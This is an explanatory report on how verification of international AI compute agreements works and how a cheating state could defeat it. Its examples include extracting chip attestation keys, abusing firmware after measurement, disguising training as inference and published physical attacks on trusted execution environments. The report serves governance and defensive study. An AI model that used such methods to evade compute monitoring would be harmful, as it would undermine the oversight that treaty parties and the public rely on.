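# Tamper-resistance of verification mechanisms in compute governance agreements

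## What does a verification system for a compute agreement check, and what counts as tampering?

A compute governance agreement is a deal in which states or companies limit how much computing power they put into artificial intelligence, or what they use it for. "Compute" means the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models and, by extension, the data centres that house them. Compute appeals to negotiators as something to limit because large training runs need big sites that use a lot of power, very few firms can make the best chips, and a chip's operations can be counted. A verification system consists of the devices, records and inspections that each party uses to check that the others are keeping the deal. A party that intends to cheat will look for ways to defeat those checks, and tamper-resistance is the general term for whatever makes that harder.

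Such agreements between states are still proposals, but they are now actively debated. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, responded in August with a report urging Washington to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. In September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The agenda that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined on 10 November covered model testing, human control and incident alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026),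 which does not mention checks on chips. The leaders' meeting nine days later brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

### One promise, several claims

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that a list of data centres on each side will run only inference (using a finished model to answer requests) and no large-scale training (the long computation that produces a new model). When A checks a site in B, A is the verifier, which demands evidence and checks it, and B is the prover, whose chips or data centre are being examined. The roles swap when B checks a site in A. B's declared compute is the chips and sites it has reported under the agreement and opened to monitoring.

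A cannot settle the question by looking at the hardware, because most chips that run AI models can also train them. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 post that condenses a longer paper on verification by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, uses this case to explain the problem. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns for international limits on AI. B also will not let foreign inspectors read its customers' data or its models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A therefore needs evidence that answers the question and reveals little else.

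So the promise breaks down into narrower claims. A has to know where B's chips are, since checks at a site don't cover chips that have left it, and how much they compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations (the elementary calculations that a chip performs). A also has to know whether the chips are training models or serving them, and perhaps which model they serve, if the parties permit only models that have passed agreed safety tests. Where some training is allowed, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* adds the claim that the training uses agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

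### How the checks work

On-chip attestation uses remote attestation, in which a device signs a statement about what hardware and software it is running. The chip signs with a secret key. Engineers call the component that holds this key the "root of trust" because the device's other security claims depend on it. The workload may also run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator. In the inference-only case, B's chips would sign statements that they had loaded approved serving software, and A would check the signatures from abroad.

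Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A chip that replies after 10 milliseconds is therefore within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

Off-chip sensors measure power draw, heat or network traffic. A network tap, for instance, copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable, which is useful because large training runs need chips to exchange data at high bandwidth. Power draw is a side channel, an unintended path by which information leaves a system. A uses such channels to learn whether B is training, but B worries that they will also leak its secrets.

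Recorded evidence with recomputation works more like an audit. B logs its work and gives A a cryptographic commitment to the log, which is a short fingerprint, usually a hash, that fixes the data without revealing it. A then picks a sample of the logged work, and hardware that both sides trust reruns it to check whether the results match. Because B committed before it knew which pieces A would pick, it cannot rewrite the log to fit the sample.

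The oldest method is physical inspection. Inspectors visit, count chips, look for signs of interference and set up cameras. MIRI compares this to the inspections under the START nuclear treaties.

Each of these checks depends on its trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. A larger base gives an attacker more places to tamper. For a signed statement from a chip, the base includes the chip's design, the factory that made it and its firmware (the low-level software built into a device). For a power meter, it may be only the meter, the wiring and the recorder.

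### Tampering, and the equipment that opposes it

Tampering is a deliberate act that makes a check on declared compute give a false result, or no result. B might alter a sensor, extract a chip's key and sign false statements with it, or submit a falsified log. B might also leave the equipment alone and disguise the work, so that training produces the power and traffic patterns of inference. Designers have to plan for this as well as for physical interference, because it defeats the check without breaking any seal.

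Three words describe how equipment can oppose an attacker, and the differences matter a good deal in a treaty.

- **Tamper-resistant** equipment is hard to alter or bypass, at a stated cost to the attacker. Makers of bank safes work this way: they rate a safe by how many minutes it holds out against particular tools, and do not claim that it holds out for ever.
- **Tamper-evident** equipment is built so that alteration leaves a trace that an inspector can find. The plastic ring under the cap of a medicine bottle stops nobody, but the next person to pick up the bottle can see that someone has opened it.
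- **Tamper-responsive** equipment acts when it senses intrusion. Some cash boxes spray dye over the banknotes if a thief forces the lid; an electronic device can erase its keys.

A safe fails when the attacker has more time and money than it was rated to withstand. A seal fails if nobody inspects it, or if the attacker can make a convincing copy. A device that erases its keys fails if the attacker can disable its sensors before breaking in. With this kind of device, a false alarm also destroys an honest party's equipment.

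In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) proposes tamper-evident assurance and rejects the "tamper-proof" standard that policy papers often ask for. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects declared nuclear sites. If a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence that somebody can later detect. This goal is more realistic when the party being verified is a state, since a well-equipped national laboratory can probably open any single chip. It requires inspectors to keep returning and to know what an untouched device looks like.

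### Openings over a device's life

Many people have access to a verification device, whether it is a chip with a built-in key or a meter bolted to a rack. During design, a disloyal engineer or a government pressuring a firm can plant a flaw in the circuit or firmware, and every unit made afterwards will have it. Someone who can alter the product at the chip factory or during packaging can likewise affect many units. The maker also fuses secret keys into chips such as Nvidia's H100 during manufacture, so a person who copied the keys then could later impersonate the chips without touching them. Ansari considers compromise at these early stages a more serious threat from states than laboratory work on finished chips, because editing thousands of chips one at a time would be uneconomical even for a state.

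Shipping gives an attacker a chance to steal chips, or to replace a genuine unit with a doctored one, while no one is watching. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that acquiring chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed for a violation falls. At installation, a sound device may be put in the wrong place. For example, a tap on one cable misses data sent over another. A chip may also be registered under a false identity, which makes every later count wrong.

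During operation, the prover, B, has a large advantage because it possesses the chips. It controls the room, electricity and cooling, and it can try again after each failed attack. It might load altered firmware, disturb the power supply to cause errors, or extract a chip's private key. According to MIRI, current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from taking the key and using it to fake the chip's location.

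Repair complicates verification because it gives B a legitimate reason to open a cabinet, break a seal and replace a part. A verifier who treats every broken seal as a violation will accuse innocent technicians, but accepting every explanation would make the seals useless. Retirement is also a problem because a chip that B reports as scrapped may keep working elsewhere, and its key can still sign statements unless someone destroys or revokes it. One remedy in Ansari's catalogue is a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for nuclear material.

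The verifier may also have opportunities to tamper. If it is home to the chip firms, it has an advantage during design and manufacture. The prover then has its own reason for suspicion, since a monitoring device could also be used to spy.

### Chips that nobody declared

B can also cheat by leaving the monitored sites untouched and training its model elsewhere, on chips that A doesn't know about. Better keys, seals and sensors don't prevent this, so undeclared compute limits what tamper-resistance can achieve. Once defeating the monitoring at a declared site is harder for B than building a hidden site, hardening the declared site further helps A very little. MIRI warns that monitoring large data centres gives cheats an incentive to spread training over many small ones.

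Koopmanschap and Barten base their taxonomy on the principle that wherever enough computing capacity exists to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. The parties therefore have to prevent violations inside monitored sites, make sure that new chips go to such sites, and find existing chips that nobody declared. The eight proposals focus mostly on the monitored sites, but the search for undeclared chips fails first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

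Their unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, so satellite images usually reveal it. At 1,000, the chillers look like those on hospitals and hotels, and at 100, the site fits inside a 12-metre container. This applies when the owner doesn't try to hide the site. They conclude that if owners actively conceal sites, nobody can rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

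Those sizes can be roughly compared with the proposed limits by assuming that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and that training achieves 40% of this. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would complete about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is over the ceiling in two of the four proposals that set one (10^24 and 10^25) and far below it in the other two (10^27). A hidden site with 100,000 would reach 10^27 in under ten months. Sites at the edge of detection could therefore breach a strict agreement, while only the largest sites that anyone might hope to conceal could breach a loose one.

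Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is uncertain. It rests on one open-source image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. Supply records can also help locate chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If the parties also track all new chips from the factory onward, they need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement, and the search does not grow with each year's production.

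### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy instead considers whether engineers can build the mechanisms. It lists 20, grouped by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and places each on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have functional prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear route to construction. Several mechanisms span more than one step. His ratings, applied to the families of check described above, are as follows.

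| Family | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Off-chip sensors (power) | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for telling AI work from other heavy computing |
| Location checks | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strongly tamper-resistant hardware |
| On-chip attestation | Near-term on existing commercial technology; requires R&D to withstand a state with physical access |
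| Recorded evidence (proof of training) | Requires R&D |

His main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. He names on-chip counters of operations, cryptographic proof of training, and off-switches built into the hardware. Nobody has fabricated the leading designs for on-chip counters and off-switches or tested them against physical attack.

The mismatch is narrower than that summary suggests. Ansari also gives high treaty ratings to inspections, power monitoring and chip registries, all of which exist in some form or need only engineering. These methods establish where chips are and how hard they are running, but checking the inference-only promise requires knowing what the chips were computing, and the methods for that are immature. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, not the judgment of an expert panel, and he allows that classified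 work may be further along.

Time is also a constraint. Ansari relies on an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to carry them. Work that began in 2026 would finish somewhere between late 2031 and 2034. A few governments can insist on new features because chipmaking is concentrated, but he estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one.

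Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about declared sites. They expect inspectors, cameras, sensors, on-chip mechanisms and recomputation to suffice together, because if the evidence leaves doubt, the parties can cut the power and verify that it stays off. This fallback depends little on secure chips, but it also ends the inference that A and B agreed to allow. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that the cameras are "tamper-proof", and they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Ansari's low ratings apply to the harder task of verifying what chips do while they run. On his timetable, an agreement signed in the next few years would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, seals and meters, with signed statements from existing chips as supporting evidence.

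## When would a party risk tampering, and what deters it?

An attacker with enough time and money can probably defeat any single seal, camera, meter or signed statement that an early agreement would rely on. Whether a party tries depends on its capabilities, what it would gain, how likely the others are to catch it and what they would do then. Engineers can raise the chance of catching a cheat, but the gain from cheating and the penalty for it are mostly up to governments.

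### What different attackers can bring

Ansari sorts attackers into companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states. They differ in more than budget, and the table lists what each could plausibly bring to an attack.

| Attacker | Money and skill | Physical access | Insiders | Control of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Worth spending only up to what evasion saves or earns | Full access to its own chips | Its own staff, some of whom may object | Little, since it is a customer |
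| Well-funded non-state group | Enough for commercial laboratory tools | Chips that it buys, rents or steals | A few people whom it recruits or bribes | Little |
| State | Specialised semiconductor laboratories | Any site on its territory | Officials and firms that it can order to help | Can compel domestic firms and infiltrate foreign ones |

Ansari expects companies to attack a check's logic rather than its hardware. They might change firmware that a chip doesn't properly protect, or reshape a workload so that monitoring software misclassifies it. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle counter these attacks. A well-funded group in a country that tolerates it could also attack selected chips physically with commercially available equipment, for example by measuring their power draw to learn secrets. A state's specialists can open a chip and edit its circuits.

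A party's budget is an imperfect predictor of whether its tampering will succeed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, note that individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading firms. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high certification. A state, unlike that student, could exploit such a flaw across thousands of chips, in buildings where nobody would object.

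### When governments and their firms work together

In commercial security, a customer can normally trust somebody, such as the chip's maker or the cloud provider, but between rival states there may be nobody to trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that proposes a monitoring system for existing data centres, considers a worst case in which the prover is a government and all its domestic companies. In the example of states A and B, B's chip designers, data centre operators and AI developers would all help B deceive A.

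A then loses many of the usual shortcuts. For example, it can't rely on the counters inside B's chips to report how much work the chips did if the firm that designed the counters is helping B cheat. Several computer-security experts told Baker and colleagues that such scenarios differ from the threats they usually plan for. However, A can ask for things that no commercial customer would get, such as sending its own inspectors into the building. A company that cheats without its government's help is a much easier problem, because B's own police and regulators also have reason to stop it.

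The draft also assumes that the verifier, A's government and firms, wants to use the system to steal B's model weights, code and training data. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could build network taps and sensors with hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Stolen data could leave through the link that legitimately carries evidence to A, through a side channel that crosses the site's boundary, or with inspectors and guards whom A has recruited. B can limit what the link carries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device that sends A only hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. B receives a copy of every hash so that it can confirm that nothing else went out. B can also escort inspectors, as states do in nuclear arms control, and insist that each team include people of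 different backgrounds who watch one another.

Even an honest B has good reason to refuse a check that reveals too much. A cheating B can give the same reason, which makes it harder for A to tell whether B is refusing in order to hide a violation.

### Cheats who need to stay hidden

Tamper-resistance cannot make every attack by a state impossible, so most proposals rest on a more modest idea from cryptography. Cryptographers traditionally planned for "semi-honest" parties, who follow the rules but try to learn from what they see, or for "malicious" ones, who will do anything. Planning only for semi-honest parties gives weak protection, but guarding against malicious ones takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added a type in between, the covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. They thought this described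 much of business, politics and diplomacy.

The deterrence factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the minimum probability that the honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat. A factor of 0.9 means they will detect any attempt at least 90% of the time, but an undetected attempt may succeed completely. One protocol shows why a high factor takes little extra work to achieve. A party that has to send an encrypted program sends several copies. The recipient opens all but one, chosen at random, to check that they are genuine, then uses the last. If the sender doctors one of three copies, the recipient has a two in three chance of catching the fraud. With ten copies, the chance is nine in ten.

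Whether that deters anyone depends on the stakes. Aumann and Lindell leave the penalty outside their definition, though they say that parties weigh the risk of getting caught against the benefits. The working draft puts this as a rule: the system deters cheating when

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. At a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to be worth more than twice the gain. At 95%, it has to be only slightly larger than the gain.

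This assumes that B keeps its gain after A catches it. If A can take the gain away, B enjoys it only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes *p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*. The penalty must then exceed the gain if the chance of detection is 50%, but only about a twentieth of the gain if the chance is 95%. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about bank robbers, who have less to fear if they may keep the money after their arrest.

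A trained model is a file that B can copy and hide, so A can't reliably confiscate it. A can deny B the gain only by discovering the violation before training finishes, which makes speed as important as the final detection rate. According to Baker and colleagues, the cost of a check usually rises roughly in proportion to its speed, because faster checks require more frequent reporting and inspection.

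### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a fraction *f* of B's logged workloads is illicit, and that A checks *n* of them at random. One check misses with probability 1 − *f*, and all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. A therefore catches at least one illicit workload with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the workloads are illicit, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 0.1% are illicit, A needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. In general, when the illicit fraction *f* is small, A needs about 3/*f* checks. Cankaya and colleagues give nearly the same example for their gateway, where 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of records, however much traffic the site handles.

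The smallest fraction A should worry about depends on the site and the agreement. The table below assumes a declared site of 100,000 H100s, workloads of similar size, and the same estimated training speed as before (40% of 10^15 operations per second per chip).

| Share of work that is illicit | Equivalent number of chips | Operations in 90 days | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
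| 10% | 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | about 30 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3 × 10^23 | about 3,000 |

The strictest proposed limit on training is 10^24 operations. Diverting 1% of such a site for three months would break it, but diverting 0.1% would not. A few hundred checks are therefore enough to detect a diversion that would break the limit, and A could complete them in the first week at 43 a day. Sampling works much less well against a single forbidden act. If B runs one illicit workload among a million, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

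The formula holds only under three assumptions. First, A must choose at random, and B must not be able to predict or influence the choice. Second, each check must detect any illicit workload it covers. If B's disguises defeat half the checks, 300 of them detect a 1% violation 78% of the time instead of 95%, and if the disguises always work, no number of checks will help. Third, the records must be complete. A sample drawn from the log can't contain a job that B never logged, so A needs separate evidence, such as power readings or tapped traffic, that the log accounts for everything the chips did. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, assume that guards or cameras ensure that all traffic passes through their gateway. B would do better to undermine one of these assumptions than to hope that the sample misses its violation.

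### Where deterrence can fail

The working draft stresses that a covert adversary has to stay hidden every time, because the defender needs to catch it only once. B can weaken the defender's advantage by building a copy of the monitored site, practising in private and using only the attacks that work reliably. The draft acknowledges this but argues that a real attack would still have to get through every defence at the same time. B would also have to make A's monitors produce convincing false output, since a monitor that went silent would alert A.

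That is a fair reply as long as the replica differs from the real site in ways B can't discover. People and the timing of surprise inspections are hard to copy. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties publish some technical details so that outsiders can test them, and keep others secret so that a cheat can't prepare for everything. But B will be reluctant to accept secret features in equipment it already suspects of spying.

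A more serious problem arises when the gain *G* is larger than any penalty A can impose and B keeps what it gained, because even certain detection then doesn't deter B. Some leaders may see AI in these terms. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said he was unsure about pausing dangerous AI development because China might not pause too. A government that thinks a lead in AI would be decisive has a strong motive to cheat, and it will expect its rival to have the same motive. Verification can reassure it that its rival isn't cheating, but doesn't reduce its own motive to cheat. Against such a government, A benefits most from early warning, which gives it time to respond before the lead exists.

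The penalty for tampering also has to be credible. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze tampering only up to detection and do not specify what response would deter it. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from sanctions and export controls to withdrawing security guarantees and even cyber or military attacks, and observe that these hurt both sides. B may reasonably doubt that A would start a trade war over a broken seal. The nuclear precedent is not very reassuring, because the IAEA mainly refers apparent violations to states through the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

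A's most believable threat is to stop complying too. A would want to do this anyway once it knew that B was training, so it doesn't need to convince anyone that it would follow through. B would then lose whatever the agreement was worth to it. This deters a government that wants the limits to last, but has little effect on one that joined to gain a head start.

### Evidence of tampering or protection against it

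The idea of a covert adversary supports Ansari's preference for tamper-evident equipment when the prover is a state. Against companies and non-state groups, he asks only that protection make evasion more expensive than compliance. Against a state, he relies on inspectors, who could cut open a sample chip and examine its layers, or notice that the chips on site don't match the registry. The more chips B tampers with, the likelier inspectors are to find one of them. If B can't accept being caught, a good chance that tampering will leave traces is enough to deter it.

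The best objection to relying on tamper evidence is that it can arrive too late. On the estimate used above, 100,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations in about three days. If that is the limit, B will probably have finished its model weeks before inspectors who come every three months find the broken seal. Under a limit of 10^27, the same chips would need more than nine months, which would give the inspectors three chances to interrupt the training. Tamper evidence therefore suits loose limits much better than strict ones, unless cameras or sensors report interference at once.

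Tamper evidence also fails against flaws planted at the factory, because an altered chip then looks like all the others. Ansari considers such flaws the greater threat from states. Tamper evidence does not help at undeclared sites either, because no inspector visits them. For those sites, Baker and colleagues consider chips that nobody can alter and that refuse to run forbidden work. Such chips would obstruct a violation without an inspector present.

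These objections show that tamper evidence is insufficient by itself, but not that tamper-proof equipment is available. Baker and colleagues say that such chips face major technical problems, and that a power to switch off another country's computers invites abuse. According to the working draft, full assurance against a highly capable attacker is unlikely soon, if ever. The draft treats seals as one of several defences at a site that guards, cameras or sensors watch continuously. For strict limits, continuous monitoring seems a better use of money than stronger seals checked only at occasional visits.

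### Six layers

Since every check can fail, Baker and colleagues recommend using several that fail in different ways. They drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews to identify six "layers", each of which could, if fully developed, verify every part of an agreement. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips; network taps on the connections between chips; and analog sensors such as power meters, combined with recomputation of samples of the declared work. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

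If three layers work independently and each catches half of all attempts, an attempt escapes all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%. But if one flaw lets the same half of attempts past all three, they catch only 50%, the same as one layer. Taps and power meters could share such a flaw if both depend on the same analysis computers, the same guards, or equipment with a common fault. Counting layers therefore overstates security unless someone has checked for shared flaws.

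Layers also have to cover the whole agreement. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared sites did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden sites. If B is sensible, it will cheat where A is least likely to catch it. If A would catch 99% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden sites, B will build a hidden site, and A's overall chance of catching B is about 30%.

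The layers that depend on people can also expose tampering with equipment, because somebody has to find the flaw, open the cabinets or change the chip's design. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally know about a design change, since it requires several approvals and physical tests. The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of how likely a report is. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, A has an 18% chance of hearing about it when 20 people know and a 95% chance when 300 do. Large models involve teams on this scale. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini.

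In practice, people who fear the same security service don't decide independently. B can also restrict the secret to a small, loyal group, which can shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these layers unclear. Yet states could set up these layers with little preparation, while the technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress.

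### Faults that look like violations

A hash mismatch may result from tampering by B, but also from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory or a mistake in the checking software. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls this the attribution problem, and projects that the system will screen millions of workloads a day. At a million checks a day, a false alarm rate of one per million produces one false alarm a day on average. If B commits one real violation in a year and it sets off one alarm, A will receive it among about 365 false ones, so any given alarm, taken on its own, has less than a 0.3% chance of being real.

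If A treats every alarm as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The draft cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. But if B knows it can blame a malfunction, the risk of detection deters it less. Suppose A detects a violation with 95% probability and has an even chance of convincing other governments that it was deliberate. B then faces a penalty less than half the time, so the penalty has to be about twice as large to deter it as it would if every detection led to a penalty.

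The number of alarms can help distinguish a violation from a fault. A violation that takes up 0.1% of the work would set off about 1,000 alarms in a million reliable checks, compared with the usual one. To hide among faults that occur once per million checks, B would have to limit the violation to a millionth of the site's work, far too little to train a large model. Violations are easier to hide when equipment is less reliable. If honest workloads failed 0.1% of checks, A would see 1,000 alarms without any violation, and the same violation would only double that number. The parties therefore need to measure the fault rate under normal conditions before the agreement starts, and the draft calls for testing to find the typical false alarms and their sources.

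Even when a violation is proven, it may be unclear whether a company acted alone or on its government's orders. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations they discover. Since B's government can see much more of what happens on its territory than A can, its failure to report would suggest complicity. A prompt report would be weaker evidence of innocence, because a colluding government could report one company and let it take the blame.

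Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous findings. A first asks for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts like those used under arms-control treaties. If the answer doesn't satisfy A, it can examine the suspicious site, company or activity more closely, with more samples, interviews and inspections. The IAEA similarly has a nuclear facility's whole inventory recounted. The burden of these checks also gives B a reason to keep its equipment in order.

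The next step is to reveal more than the "pass" or "fail" that A normally receives from a test. The test could release further details, and more people could look at the records directly, starting with B's own employees and ending, in an extreme case, with A's inspectors reading B's code. Even a few kilobytes might expose an algorithm or a little of the training data. A dishonest verifier would therefore have a reason to raise false alarms, and B will want limits on how often A can demand these disclosures. In an emergency, A could ask B to switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, which would end any violation there but at a high economic cost. The parties could also impose partial penalties for repeated ambiguous incidents, so that B couldn't build up a large violation from small ones that each look like a fault.

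The working draft calls for a procedure that both sides agree on in advance and that always ends in a finding of either error or malice, but it leaves the design open. B could prevent any finding by refusing to continue. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal a violation of the agreement's procedures, and mention that nuclear inspectors can presume the worst when a state doesn't cooperate. For penalizing refusal to be fair, the agreement has to specify which disclosures A may demand at each step. Otherwise, B might have to choose between giving up its secrets and looking guilty.

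## Can security hardware inside the chip hold out against the chip's owner?

If A could trust the statements that B's chips sign, it would need fewer inspectors and have fewer ambiguous alarms to argue over. But the chips sit in B's building, and B can take them apart.

### How a chip proves what it runs

Remote attestation follows much the same steps on most server chips. Where B has promised to run only inference, it would go like this:

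1. The maker gives each chip its own secret key, usually by setting microscopic fuses in the silicon, and records the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the secret key can produce one.
2. When the chip powers on, it goes through secure boot. A small program that nobody can change checks that the firmware carries the maker's signature and halts if it doesn't. Many chips also refuse firmware older than the version they last ran, so that an owner can't bring back an old flaw.
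3. Before running the firmware and then the serving software, the chip "measures" them, which means that it computes a hash of each. Changing one character of the software would change its hash.
4. A sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip puts this number and the hashes into a report and signs it with the secret key. Because of the random number, B can't send A an old report again.
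5. A checks the signature against the maker's record, confirms that the random number is its own, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

This establishes what the chip loaded. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a scheme from the company EQTY Lab that covers the work that follows. The hardware keys sign a record of the starting software together with a temporary key, which then signs any data or code the machine loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against these signatures.

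If the secret key leaks, the chip may still boot and measure correctly, but A's check in step 5 becomes worthless, because B can write any report it likes on an ordinary computer and sign it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) therefore recommends that each chip generate its own key, so that no copy ever exists outside the chip, and that a registry list the public keys. A can then notice when the same key signs for two chips, so B has to steal roughly one key for each chip it wants to misreport.

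B uses a firmware flaw to change what the chip does after step 3, once the measuring is over. The signature is genuine and the hashes match, because the parties approved the flawed version. The report is still accurate about what the chip loaded, but A can't tell from it what the chip did next.

B could also do the forbidden work without tampering with the keys or firmware, by running a program that nobody measured. It could collect a valid report from a chip running approved software, then restart the chip with training software and never request another report. Petrie and Aarne point out that a TEE makes it harder to falsify the record of a workload but doesn't stop a developer from running something else. The reports, like B's logs, therefore have to account for every chip at the site at all hours.

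### Why cloud security is a poor guide

Chipmakers developed TEEs mainly for cloud computing, where a customer runs software on someone else's machine. TEEs protect the customer from a prying cloud provider, other tenants on the same machine, and outsiders who have broken into the provider's software.

The protection does not extend to attacks by someone who opens the server's case. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models (the lists of attacks that a product should withstand) for this kind of computing have always excluded physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for cloud services, because a provider that took its servers apart to spy on customers would risk its whole business, and it has its own reasons to keep strangers out of the building.

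Under a compute agreement, a potential attacker owns the building that houses the chips and employs its guards. O'Gara and colleagues observe that most work on chip security has tried to protect the user, but here the user may be the attacker. They conclude that the physical security of today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) doesn't suit an untrusted operator or a site that nobody inspects.

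Claims about secure data centres can mislead for the same reason. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could use proven technology to build sites today that protect AI models from the most advanced states. These sites depend on restricted physical access, limited connectivity and fixed software, which help an owner keep foreign spies out but do little for A when A suspects the owner.

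TEEs also require trust in the chip's maker, which rival states may not share.

### Broken enclaves, from 2018 to 2025

Researchers have found ways around TEEs almost every year. Spectre and Meltdown, made public in 2018, showed that the shortcuts processors take to run faster can leak data across boundaries programmers had relied on. The three main server products are Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine (the simulated computer a cloud customer rents). The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists later attacks on all three: Downfall on SGX and CacheWarp on SEV-SNP in 2023, and TDXdown and Heckler on TDX in 2024. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check the signatures on their own low-level code that could let an attacker load a malicious version.

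Chipmakers can usually respond to flaws of this kind with an update, but they responded differently to three physical attacks on servers that researchers published in autumn 2025.

Three attacks have broken security hardware in Intel and AMD processors, and all three require physical access to the server. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4 memory, an older type. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, broke SGX on similar machines. Keysight puts the cost of the equipment for these two attacks at $50 to $1,000. TEE.fail, a follow-up to WireTap, extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with current DDR5 memory. It also requires control of the operating system and costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel and AMD responded to Battering RAM by saying that physical attacks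 are outside their products' threat models. Intel said the same about WireTap, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position.

AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its response to the Battering RAM attack, that it planned no mitigation. SecurityWeek reported that Intel pointed to an extra memory-encryption feature on some of its processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically. That is sound advice for a cloud company, but under an agreement the machine would be guarded by B, the party the hardware is supposed to hold out against.

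TEE.fail matters most to A because it caused the leaked-key failure on real products. The leaked keys included attestation keys from fully updated machines that counted as trusted. These keys also undermined Nvidia's protected mode for AI chips, and SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could use them to run AI workloads without any TEE protection.

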